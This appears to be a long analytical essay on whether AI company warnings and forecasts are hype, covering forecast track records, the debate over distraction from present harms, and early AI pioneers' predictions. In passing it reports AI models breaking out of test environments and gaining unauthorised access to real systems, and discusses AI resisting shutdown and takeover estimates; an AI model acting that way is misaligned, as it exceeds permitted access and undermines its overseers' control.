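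The argument from interest also applies only to claims that readers must take on the speaker's word. If a company publishes a proof or a repeatable test, readers can check it themselves. Some bare assertions still deserve more trust than others. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* puts little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks but accepts precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the formal reports on its models, because more people and procedures guard against false statements in them.

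### People without a stake, and people who pay

One way to avoid this problem is to ask people who gain nothing from the prediction. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics without a company affiliation. More than half of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn the public, and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the prize, turned to activism the same year.

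These outsiders can be wrong too, and academics have their own careers and reputations to think about. But if company employees were only advertising, it would be odd for so many outsiders to give similar numbers. Redwood Research is a particularly useful example, because the post that accuses Amodei of "hype-y" predictions also gives a chance of about 20% that misaligned AI systems will take over the world within ten years.

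Some speakers have given their warnings at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Amodei also claims that Anthropic made a sacrifice. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), an interviewer raised the suspicion that the company's mission was all marketing. Amodei replied that Anthropic had held back its first model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety.

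A sacrifice like Kokotajlo's is strong evidence that the speaker is sincere, but much weaker evidence that the speaker is right, since people have given up fortunes for many mistaken causes. There is also a selection effect, because the news covers employees who quit in alarm but not those who are fairly unworried and stay.

Critics have interests too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and is not worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who ignores Amodei because of his shares should ignore LeCun for the same reason. Writers who make a living from attacking AI need AI to keep disappointing. Luu grades one such critic in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* and sets a good example by first disclosing personal interests: no job at an AI lab, a failed interview at one years ago, and a few start-up investments with relatively little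 in AI.

### Criti-hype

The historian Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a company makes the sensational claim that its software can read and steer people's desires, and a critic accepts the claim and warns that the software will control the population. The critic gets attention and the company gets an endorsement of its claim from an apparent opponent, but nobody checks whether the software works.

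Vinsel was writing about researchers and commentators who take their view of a technology from the people selling it. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) extends the word to people inside the companies, including Coxon, while granting that they speak in good faith. The word fits them only partly, because someone who has spent three years building these systems doesn't need to rely on company publicity to understand them.

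Anyone who alleges criti-hype has to show that the original claim was inflated. Jacobin tries to show this by arguing that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that warnings of AI takeover confuse a regular pattern in a system's output with a real cause of its behaviour. But a thermostat heats the house whether or not it has goals, and a program that reliably worked to prevent its own shutdown would be dangerous either way. According to Fortune's report on Coxon, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Such behaviour is a long way from causing extinction, but it does not depend on how anyone defines "goal".

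### Coxon, Hubinger and the boy who cried wolf

Coxon's posts of 8 September reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing toward self-improving superintelligence, and that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and stayed in the job. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports the headline figure, which covers the next ten years. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) includes the qualifications that Hubinger called current risks low and that the estimate was for a future without proper safeguards.

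The two men's interests differ. Coxon gave up his position and probably a lot of money. Hubinger kept his position, and Jacobin treats his statement as officially approved. Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible AI company, so a worried safety researcher arguably suits its image. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic had not yet solved the problem, which is awkward to tell investors just before a share sale. His estimate is also fairly ordinary for the field, since many researchers answered 10% or more in the 2024 survey, although the survey question, as Alexander quotes it, has no ten-year limit.

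The best treatment of Coxon is by a sceptic, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus rejects the forecast but defends Coxon against false stories about his career and politics. He says that Coxon, having worked at both companies, is well placed to report what people there commonly think but has no special knowledge of whether humanity will survive the decade. Coxon's sacrifice supports his account of colleagues' views much more than it supports the forecast.

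In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) objects that Coxon offered little detail and no evidence, that journalists repeated the round numbers without asking for evidence, and that the industry has sounded such alarms for years. Leading researchers and executives did use very similar language in a March 2023 open letter asking for a pause. Jones fears that people will no longer know whether a new "catastrophe" is real or is promotion for a share offering. Jones considers some of the dangers serious, such as rogue AI building bioweapons, and finds the exaggeration so frustrating for that reason.

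One reply is that a few years without extinction are almost no evidence against a warning like Hubinger's. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, gives about a 97% chance of surviving the first three, while someone who sees no risk gives 100%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.03 in the second person's favour, so survival so far gives the 2023 letter's critics little support. The fable of the boy who cried wolf is different because the villagers could look to see whether a wolf was there.

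Jones is also wrong to say that there is no evidence for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI. The record of Amodei's coding forecast shows that AI was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code by January 2026. Writing code is one part of that process, though people still directed the work.

But the complaint about trust is still valid. When no observation could count against a warning for years, people need a great deal of trust in the speaker to believe it, and the public has very little. It would help if warnings included predictions that could be checked sooner. For example, a researcher could say which dangerous ability they expect a model to show in the next twelve months, and accept the embarrassment if it doesn't.

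### Dated promises, graded by their wording

Company leaders have made some checkable near-term predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three famous ones by Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei as missed. The predictions' exact wording justifies a more detailed verdict.

| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI "smarter than any one human", "probably" | Around the end of 2025 | Missed |
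| Altman, January 2025: first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code ("I think") | September 2025 | Missed, then met at Anthropic by January 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing essentially all code ("may") | March 2026 | Met at Anthropic, not in most businesses |
| Musk, August 2026: AI superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 | Open |

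Musk offered the 2024 prediction as a guess and gave no test for "smarter", but it fails any reasonable test. By April 2026, the leading models had only just become able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Todd reports that even this was well ahead of most forecasts.

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, says that Musk's new prediction only moves the date from 2025 to 2027. That is a little unfair, because the new prediction excludes physical work but is otherwise more demanding, requiring AI to be superhuman at everything digital. Marcus is right on the larger point, though. Musk did not mention the earlier failure, and three weeks later he was giving AI until 2028, according to Jin (2026) in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each prediction and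 got no answer. He also notes that Musk's errors consistently favor his share price. That record is a much better reason to distrust Musk's predictions than the mere fact that he owns shares.

Altman's prediction is the hardest of the three to grade. The wording in his blog essay, "may see", commits him to very little. Programmers were using AI agents for real work before the end of 2025, so the first half came true in a modest sense. But Altman never said how much change in a company's output would be "material", and a reader who expected something like new colleagues by the end of the year had reason to feel misled. The ledger's grade of "missed" is fair given what that reader expected, but harsh given what Altman wrote.

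Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, but he didn't say whose code. A little over seven months later, Redwood Research judged the prediction false even on the most charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic's code. By its estimate, AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared code bases, and around 90% on a minority of teams. The figure was closer to 90% in a much broader count that included scripts used only once. Redwood Research read the original wording as roughly a 65% chance within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42. It estimated that a sceptic would have gained a little over one bit from the miss, or a likelihood ratio of slightly more than 2 to 1.

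Amodei's later comments are more troubling than the failed prediction. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then retreated to "many teams" when Benioff asked him to confirm it. Many journalists reported the first version. Redwood Research worries less about the aggressive forecast than about his failure to admit that it was wrong.

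The prediction later came true at Anthropic, but after its deadline. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding tool Claude Code, said "pretty much 100%" of its code was AI-generated. Cherny was praising his own product, but he also gave a specific figure, saying he had submitted 49 AI-written code changes in two days. The prediction was far off at most other businesses, where another Fortune (2026) article that month put the share of AI-written code at about 20% to 40%, up from almost nothing three years earlier. That article also gave Amodei's deadline as six to nine months, which is longer than the one he stated.

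Even when AI writes a large share of code, productivity also rises less than that share suggests. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code that nobody much needs.

### How much to discount

*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. The ledger's one hit among five settled forecasts is only weak support for this. The sample is tiny, and it comes from the "loudest" predictions, which are probably among the worst. A forecast that comes true four months late also counts as a miss, the same as one that never comes true.

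In Todd's comparison, what company leaders predicted would take six months took six to 18, so a listener could have corrected for the error by multiplying their predicted times by one to three. Amodei's coding prediction fits this range, since he said it would take six months at most and at Anthropic it took less than eleven.

The same rule can be tried on predictions that are still open. According to Fortune, Amodei said in January 2026 that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of a software engineer's work. Multiplying that time by one to three gives a range from July 2026 to January 2029. Musk's prediction of the end of 2027 becomes a range from then to the summer of 2030. These ranges are rough because Todd's rule comes from short forecasts about capabilities during 18 months of unusually fast progress. It may fail for longer forecasts or for predictions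 about society, such as Amodei's on entry-level jobs. It also shouldn't be applied equally to Musk and Amodei, because Musk's record is worse.

### What the law forbids

US law punishes false claims about what an AI product already does more readily than it punishes bad forecasts. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission made two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, pay a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. That September the Federal Trade Commission announced five cases over AI, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

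Forecasts have more legal protection. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors who sue a listed company over a forward-looking statement generally lose if the company attached meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. This safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't rely on it for predictions they make in theirs. Optimism in a prospectus is still legal, but courts are more forgiving when it comes with specific warnings. A company about to sell shares therefore has a legal reason to describe its dangers at length, and may include a warning of catastrophe in its prospectus on a lawyer's advice.

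## Whether talk of superintelligence draws attention from present harms

Even a sincere and accurate prediction can do damage if it takes attention needed elsewhere. Critics have long made this complaint about warnings of superintelligence. It became a public dispute in the spring of 2023, when many leading AI scientists signed two appeals.

### Two appeals and a reply

The first appeal was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Gary Marcus. The letter asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and then whether we should risk "loss of control of our civilization".

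On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The statement did not mention any harm that AI was already doing. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the center kept the text short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, but only in the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

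The best-known reply to the pause letter came from people whose work it cited in its first footnote, a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that the letter directed people toward imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from present harms. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were reproducing prejudice and polluting the supply of information, and a few people were gaining more and more power. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who wrote the statement, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

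Gebru and colleagues went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. It raises propaganda and job loss near the start, and calls for liability when AI causes harm and for watermarks on synthetic media, which Gebru and colleagues welcomed. But it does not mention the workers who label data or the artists whose work companies take. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* makes a narrower objection, that misinformation, job loss and safety problems are real risks but not in the way the letter implied.

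### The distraction argument

Set out in steps, the argument behind these replies is:

1. The attention, money and time that a society gives to the risks of AI are limited.
2. Talk of existential risk takes a large share of them.
3. That leaves people less concerned about present harms, or less active against them.
4. So society handles those harms worse than it otherwise would.

The first two premises could be true and the third false. If fear of extinction attracts people who had never thought about AI, it may draw their attention from unrelated subjects, such as sport or climate change, and some of them may go on to read about present harms, such as those from facial recognition. The argument therefore needs evidence that concern about one kind of AI risk replaces concern about the other.

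Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that talk of existential risk draws attention from present harms and found little. In the version of the argument they took from the press, such talk brings in investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and legislators toward the future. They reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates but did so by playing down the dangers of their products.

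The paper is less convincing on companies. As one example of a company's concern about present harms, it cites the head of Google calling biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable", but almost any company would say that after a public embarrassment. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

### An experiment with headlines

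Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI make people care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

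In each experiment, one group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. For a consistent style, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to resemble those of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

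The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few would look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
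| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
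| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI is somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings of immediate risks mostly stayed about the same or rose a little.

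One result suggests that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the adjusted p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one of each kind, ratings were 0.11 points higher after reading about existential risk. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so the third study is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

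Participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds about equally, which is strange for anyone who had human extinction in mind. Some of them may have used the scale loosely.

Premise 3 therefore seems wrong about ordinary readers, at least right after they have read the news. Hoes's conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is suitably modest. She says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

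But participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a legislature that spends a week on one bill can't spend that week on another. Reading five headlines in one day also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage, and most participants don't decide what a newspaper prints or a foundation funds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effect of superintelligence talk on agendas, funding and regulators as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

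### Search, money and summits

Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months before it. Swoboda and colleagues take steady or growing interest in these topics as a sign that the warnings did not draw attention from present harms. On its own this is weak evidence, because ChatGPT had made people curious about AI in general, and the searches might have risen faster without the warnings.

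It seems doubtful that talk of superintelligence draws much of the general public's attention from present harms. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even after famous warnings, and most of the Brazilian coverage that Hernandes and Corsi studied was about business and products. Product launches are more likely than talk of superintelligence to crowd present harms out of the news.

Thais argues that concern about future AI distracts researchers from present harms, because money and people are limited and choosing some questions means neglecting others. Companies that work on keeping future AI from threatening humanity have attracted massive funding, according to Thais, while organisations that work on present harms get relatively little. But this gap doesn't show that the companies' money would otherwise have gone to those organisations. Investors in AI companies would hardly have given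 it to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The League's grants from the Ford Foundation also rose, from $570,000 over five years in 2021 to $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

The argument that talk of superintelligence diverts resources from present harms is stronger for researchers than for money. In the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan writes that young researchers turn toward superintelligence because they see money and prestige there. A decade of work on controlling hypothetical systems leaves a computer scientist less time to audit real ones. Neither Thais nor O'Sullivan counts how many researchers have made that choice, but plausibly many have.

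The best evidence of distraction comes from summits. At Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers thought that other international processes and national laws were better suited to dealing with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues add that climate summits also put global warming ahead of air pollution. This defence works only if someone else takes up what the summit leaves out. O'Sullivan doubts that this happens, pointing out that Britain built a task force for extreme risks while laws against intrusive surveillance of workers fell behind.

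Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), begin with a US Senate forum in late 2023. Charles Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone in the room for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill us all, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna contrast this with people whom AI had already harmed. In February 2023, for example, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched her to footage of a car thief. The contrast is effective, but the forum is a weak example of distraction because it was one of nine and its official subject was doomsday scenarios. Schumer had devoted earlier forums to jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

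### Laws on each kind of harm

If the distraction argument is right about governments, they should have acted on catastrophic risks and neglected present harms. The main measures of 2023 to 2025 don't fit that pattern well:

| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Provisions on bias, fraud and job displacement | Developers of the largest models had to share safety information with the government |
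| EU AI Act, 2024 | Most of the law, including rules for AI in hiring | A part on systemic risks from general-purpose models |
| California, September 2024 | Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content | Newsom vetoed a bill on the largest models |
| US Take It Down Act, May 2025 | A ban on publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes | None |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Little | The largest developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |

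O'Sullivan objects that Biden's order mentioned civil rights and labour but reserved its strongest duties for the largest models. He is right, and this is some evidence of distraction. But Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both bias and catastrophe. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes the orders that followed, which cleared the way for data centres and, in December 2025, tried to stop states from regulating AI, all to secure American "dominance". Newsom also worried that the bill he vetoed would burden California's companies in a competitive global market. In both cases, fear of falling behind did far more to prevent regulation than fear of extinction did.

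The distraction argument may therefore be aimed at the wrong predictions. A government has a reason to tolerate present harms if it is promised that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, but a warning of extinction gives it a reason to regulate. O'Sullivan treats the two predictions as parts of one story, but his point that an arms race makes recklessness look patriotic applies mainly to the promise of dominance.

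### What hype can hide about AI itself

Critics also claim that hype misleads people about what AI is and how companies make it. This could be true even if people were as concerned about present harms as ever, because they might not know what those harms are.

Human labour is the clearest example. Chatbots that decline to write vile material depend on people who have read and labelled such material. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender describe this work as repetitive and often traumatic, and say gig workers and contractors do it. O'Sullivan says that hundreds of thousands of people do such work, mostly in the Global South. Anyone who credits a chatbot's good behaviour to the machine alone will overlook these workers.

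Better-paid workers can suffer from the same mistake. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The AI Con*, film studios planned in 2023 to pay screenwriters a lower rate for "rewriting" AI scripts, even if the changes were so extensive that the scripts were effectively new. Studios can more easily pay writers as assistants to AI when the public gives AI more of the credit.

Thais's evidence on error rates is better. An outside audit of a widely used sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic found that it missed most cases and raised many false alarms. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used another tool to choose which families to investigate for child mistreatment. It took two years for anyone to discover that its makers had overestimated its performance and that it made substantially more errors about Black families. Thais adds that companies often advertise the accuracy of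 such systems but, when something goes wrong, say they never meant the systems to make decisions without close human oversight, which shifts the blame to the user.

However, nobody needed to believe in superintelligence to trust the sepsis tool. Inflated claims hid its error rate until an audit revealed it. Most of Thais's evidence is about product hype of this kind, and it shows much less about whether forecasts of superintelligence hide anything.

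AI's energy use is now fairly well known. Even LLRX's *Book Review* (2025), which finds that *The AI Con* falls short, accepts its point about dangerously high energy consumption in data centres, and many Americans already oppose data centres near their homes. Bender and Hanna also allege hypocrisy, in a passage that Eye magazine quotes. They would expect people who worry about the future of humanity to press for decarbonisation, but instead they see a rush to build ever larger models. O'Sullivan's example is Musk, who has called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and whose AI company emits nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde in a working-class, largely Black community in Memphis. The charge applies much more to people who build large models than to people who campaign to stop them.

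O'Sullivan writes mainly about power. He argues that executives who describe superintelligence as inevitable and dangerous make themselves its indispensable guardians, and that citizens then stop asking whether anyone should build it. His best example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had opposed him left. This is good evidence that a major investor could help to defeat a board whose job was to put humanity first. But news outlets covered the episode heavily, even in Brazil, so talk of superintelligence did not hide it.

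O'Sullivan also says that the distraction is intentional. His evidence is mainly that executives benefit from it, but Amodei was worrying about superintelligence before he had a company to protect. Warnings can also draw attention to who holds power over AI. The pause letter said that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and Gebru and colleagues, who disliked almost everything else about the letter, quoted that line and agreed.

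### What a charge of hype can hide

Other writers complain that dismissing every large claim as hype hides large risks. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies to this editorial and groups it with a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI purely hypothetical. The editors' advice doesn't follow from their premise, because AI could harm people now and still do something worse later.

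*"The AI Con" Con* rightly complains that Bender and Hanna's picture of what AI can do would have been accurate in 2020 but has not been updated since. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer questions at random, and denied that they can reason at all. But language models now write nearly all of Anthropic's code, which they could not do by answering at random. Readers who accept the comparison will underestimate future dangers and some present ones, because software that works can be used to replace more workers and monitor more people than software that doesn't.

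net.wars' *The AI Con* (2025) reports a partial answer from Bender and Hanna, that hype can do harm without being true. An employer who believes AI can do its staff's jobs may dismiss them, and they lose their income even if it can't.

Politicians can also cite other risks as a reason not to act on catastrophic ones. Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill partly on the grounds that its focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. This is close to the reverse of the argument that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms.

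### Where the two concerns overlap

Some researchers think nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and addressing existential risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a population that has learned from fake videos to distrust all evidence might respond badly to a pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their paper a first step and leave it to others to estimate how likely such effects are. The pause letter cites the paper in the same footnote as "Stochastic Parrots".

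Alondra Nelson took a similar view in 2023, a few months after leaving the Biden administration. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes her as saying, on behalf of a group of policy researchers, that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". She had just shared a statement on AI harms that Timnit Gebru also signed.

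The two sides in the 2023 dispute wanted some of the same rules. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for outside audits, ways to identify synthetic media, and liability for harm. Gebru and colleagues called for clear labels on synthetic media, disclosure of training data, and holding builders responsible for what their systems produce. If a company has to pay for the damage its system does, it has a reason to prevent both a wrongful arrest and a leaked recipe for a pathogen.

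Arvind Narayanan, who co-writes AI Snake Oil, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to accept the distraction argument. He saw no sign of distraction in individual opinion or among the advocacy groups that influence policy. He thought that since Biden's order, campaigners against each kind of risk had often benefited from the other side's work, although the two sides were generally unwilling to cooperate.

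Laboratories still face some choices between reducing present harms and keeping future systems under control. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic material from training data, which would help against discrimination but might do nothing to keep a powerful system under human control. A laboratory with only ten safety engineers would have to decide how many to assign to this work.

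## What the founders' failed forecasts show

The failure of an old forecast is weaker evidence about a new one than it seems, and later writers have exaggerated parts of the record of AI's founders. People who call today's predictions hype often say that the founders promised human-level machines within a generation, the machines did not arrive, and funders lost patience. They conclude that a listener in 2026 should expect Legg, Amodei and Musk to be wrong as well.

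### Forecasts from 1957 to 1970

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first theorem-proving programs, said that the world already had machines that think, learn and create. He said that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

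The British mathematician I. J. Good expected even more. He argued in 1959 that a capable enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that would leave all the problems of science to machines. He guessed that the first useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would be built before 2000.

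Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence within our lifetime. By 1967 he was "convinced" that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
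| Good, 1962: machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | About the mid-1990s | Missed |
| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |

Good was the most careful of the three, since he gave ranges and something close to a probability. But his central date moved 15 years later between 1959 and 1970, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1959. Minsky went from "may" to "convinced" in six years, based on programs that played games and handled simple mathematics and language. His 1967 forecast comes closest to hype, because he claimed near-certainty on weak evidence.

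### What later writers have exaggerated

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied this history for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts to read them in context. He puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but found that people often exaggerate how extreme some of the best-known predictions were.

His clearest example is Brad Darrach's November 1970 *Life* magazine article about the Stanford robot Shakey. Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would reach genius level. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and decades later he still called the quotation "made up".

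Minsky disowned this forecast as soon as he saw it in print, before anyone could know that it would fail, so its failure can't have been his reason. Darrach was also an unreliable reporter. He misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Armstrong and Sotala nonetheless cite the article as their example of a claim that AI is just around the corner. Critics of Minsky would do better to quote his 1967 forecast, which he undoubtedly wrote.

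Simon's forecast of 1960 is genuine, and lists such as *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* still include it. He expected machines that could do everything, though he didn't expect them to leave everybody without work. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, quotes another statement from 1960, in which Simon predicted the technical ability to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to name jobs that people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This reading is too generous, because Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which people keep the jobs where machines outdo them least, even if machines can do every job.

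Simon and Minsky were also more outspoken than their colleagues. Most early publications on AI gave no date for human-level machines. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-organised the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, pressed John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more optimistic. Pierce had admitted that he was no expert on computers, but he was not persuaded and asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

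A 1972 survey asked 67 less famous researchers, all British and American computer scientists in or near the field, when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. Nearly three-quarters therefore rejected dates as early as the founders', and they were right. But 59% expected this by 2022, and that date has passed too.

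AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares this survey with ten others carried out since 2005. This survey's median answer, 50 years, was the third most distant of the eleven. The median is rough because the questionnaire apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years, but it hardly suggests that the profession was overly enthusiastic.

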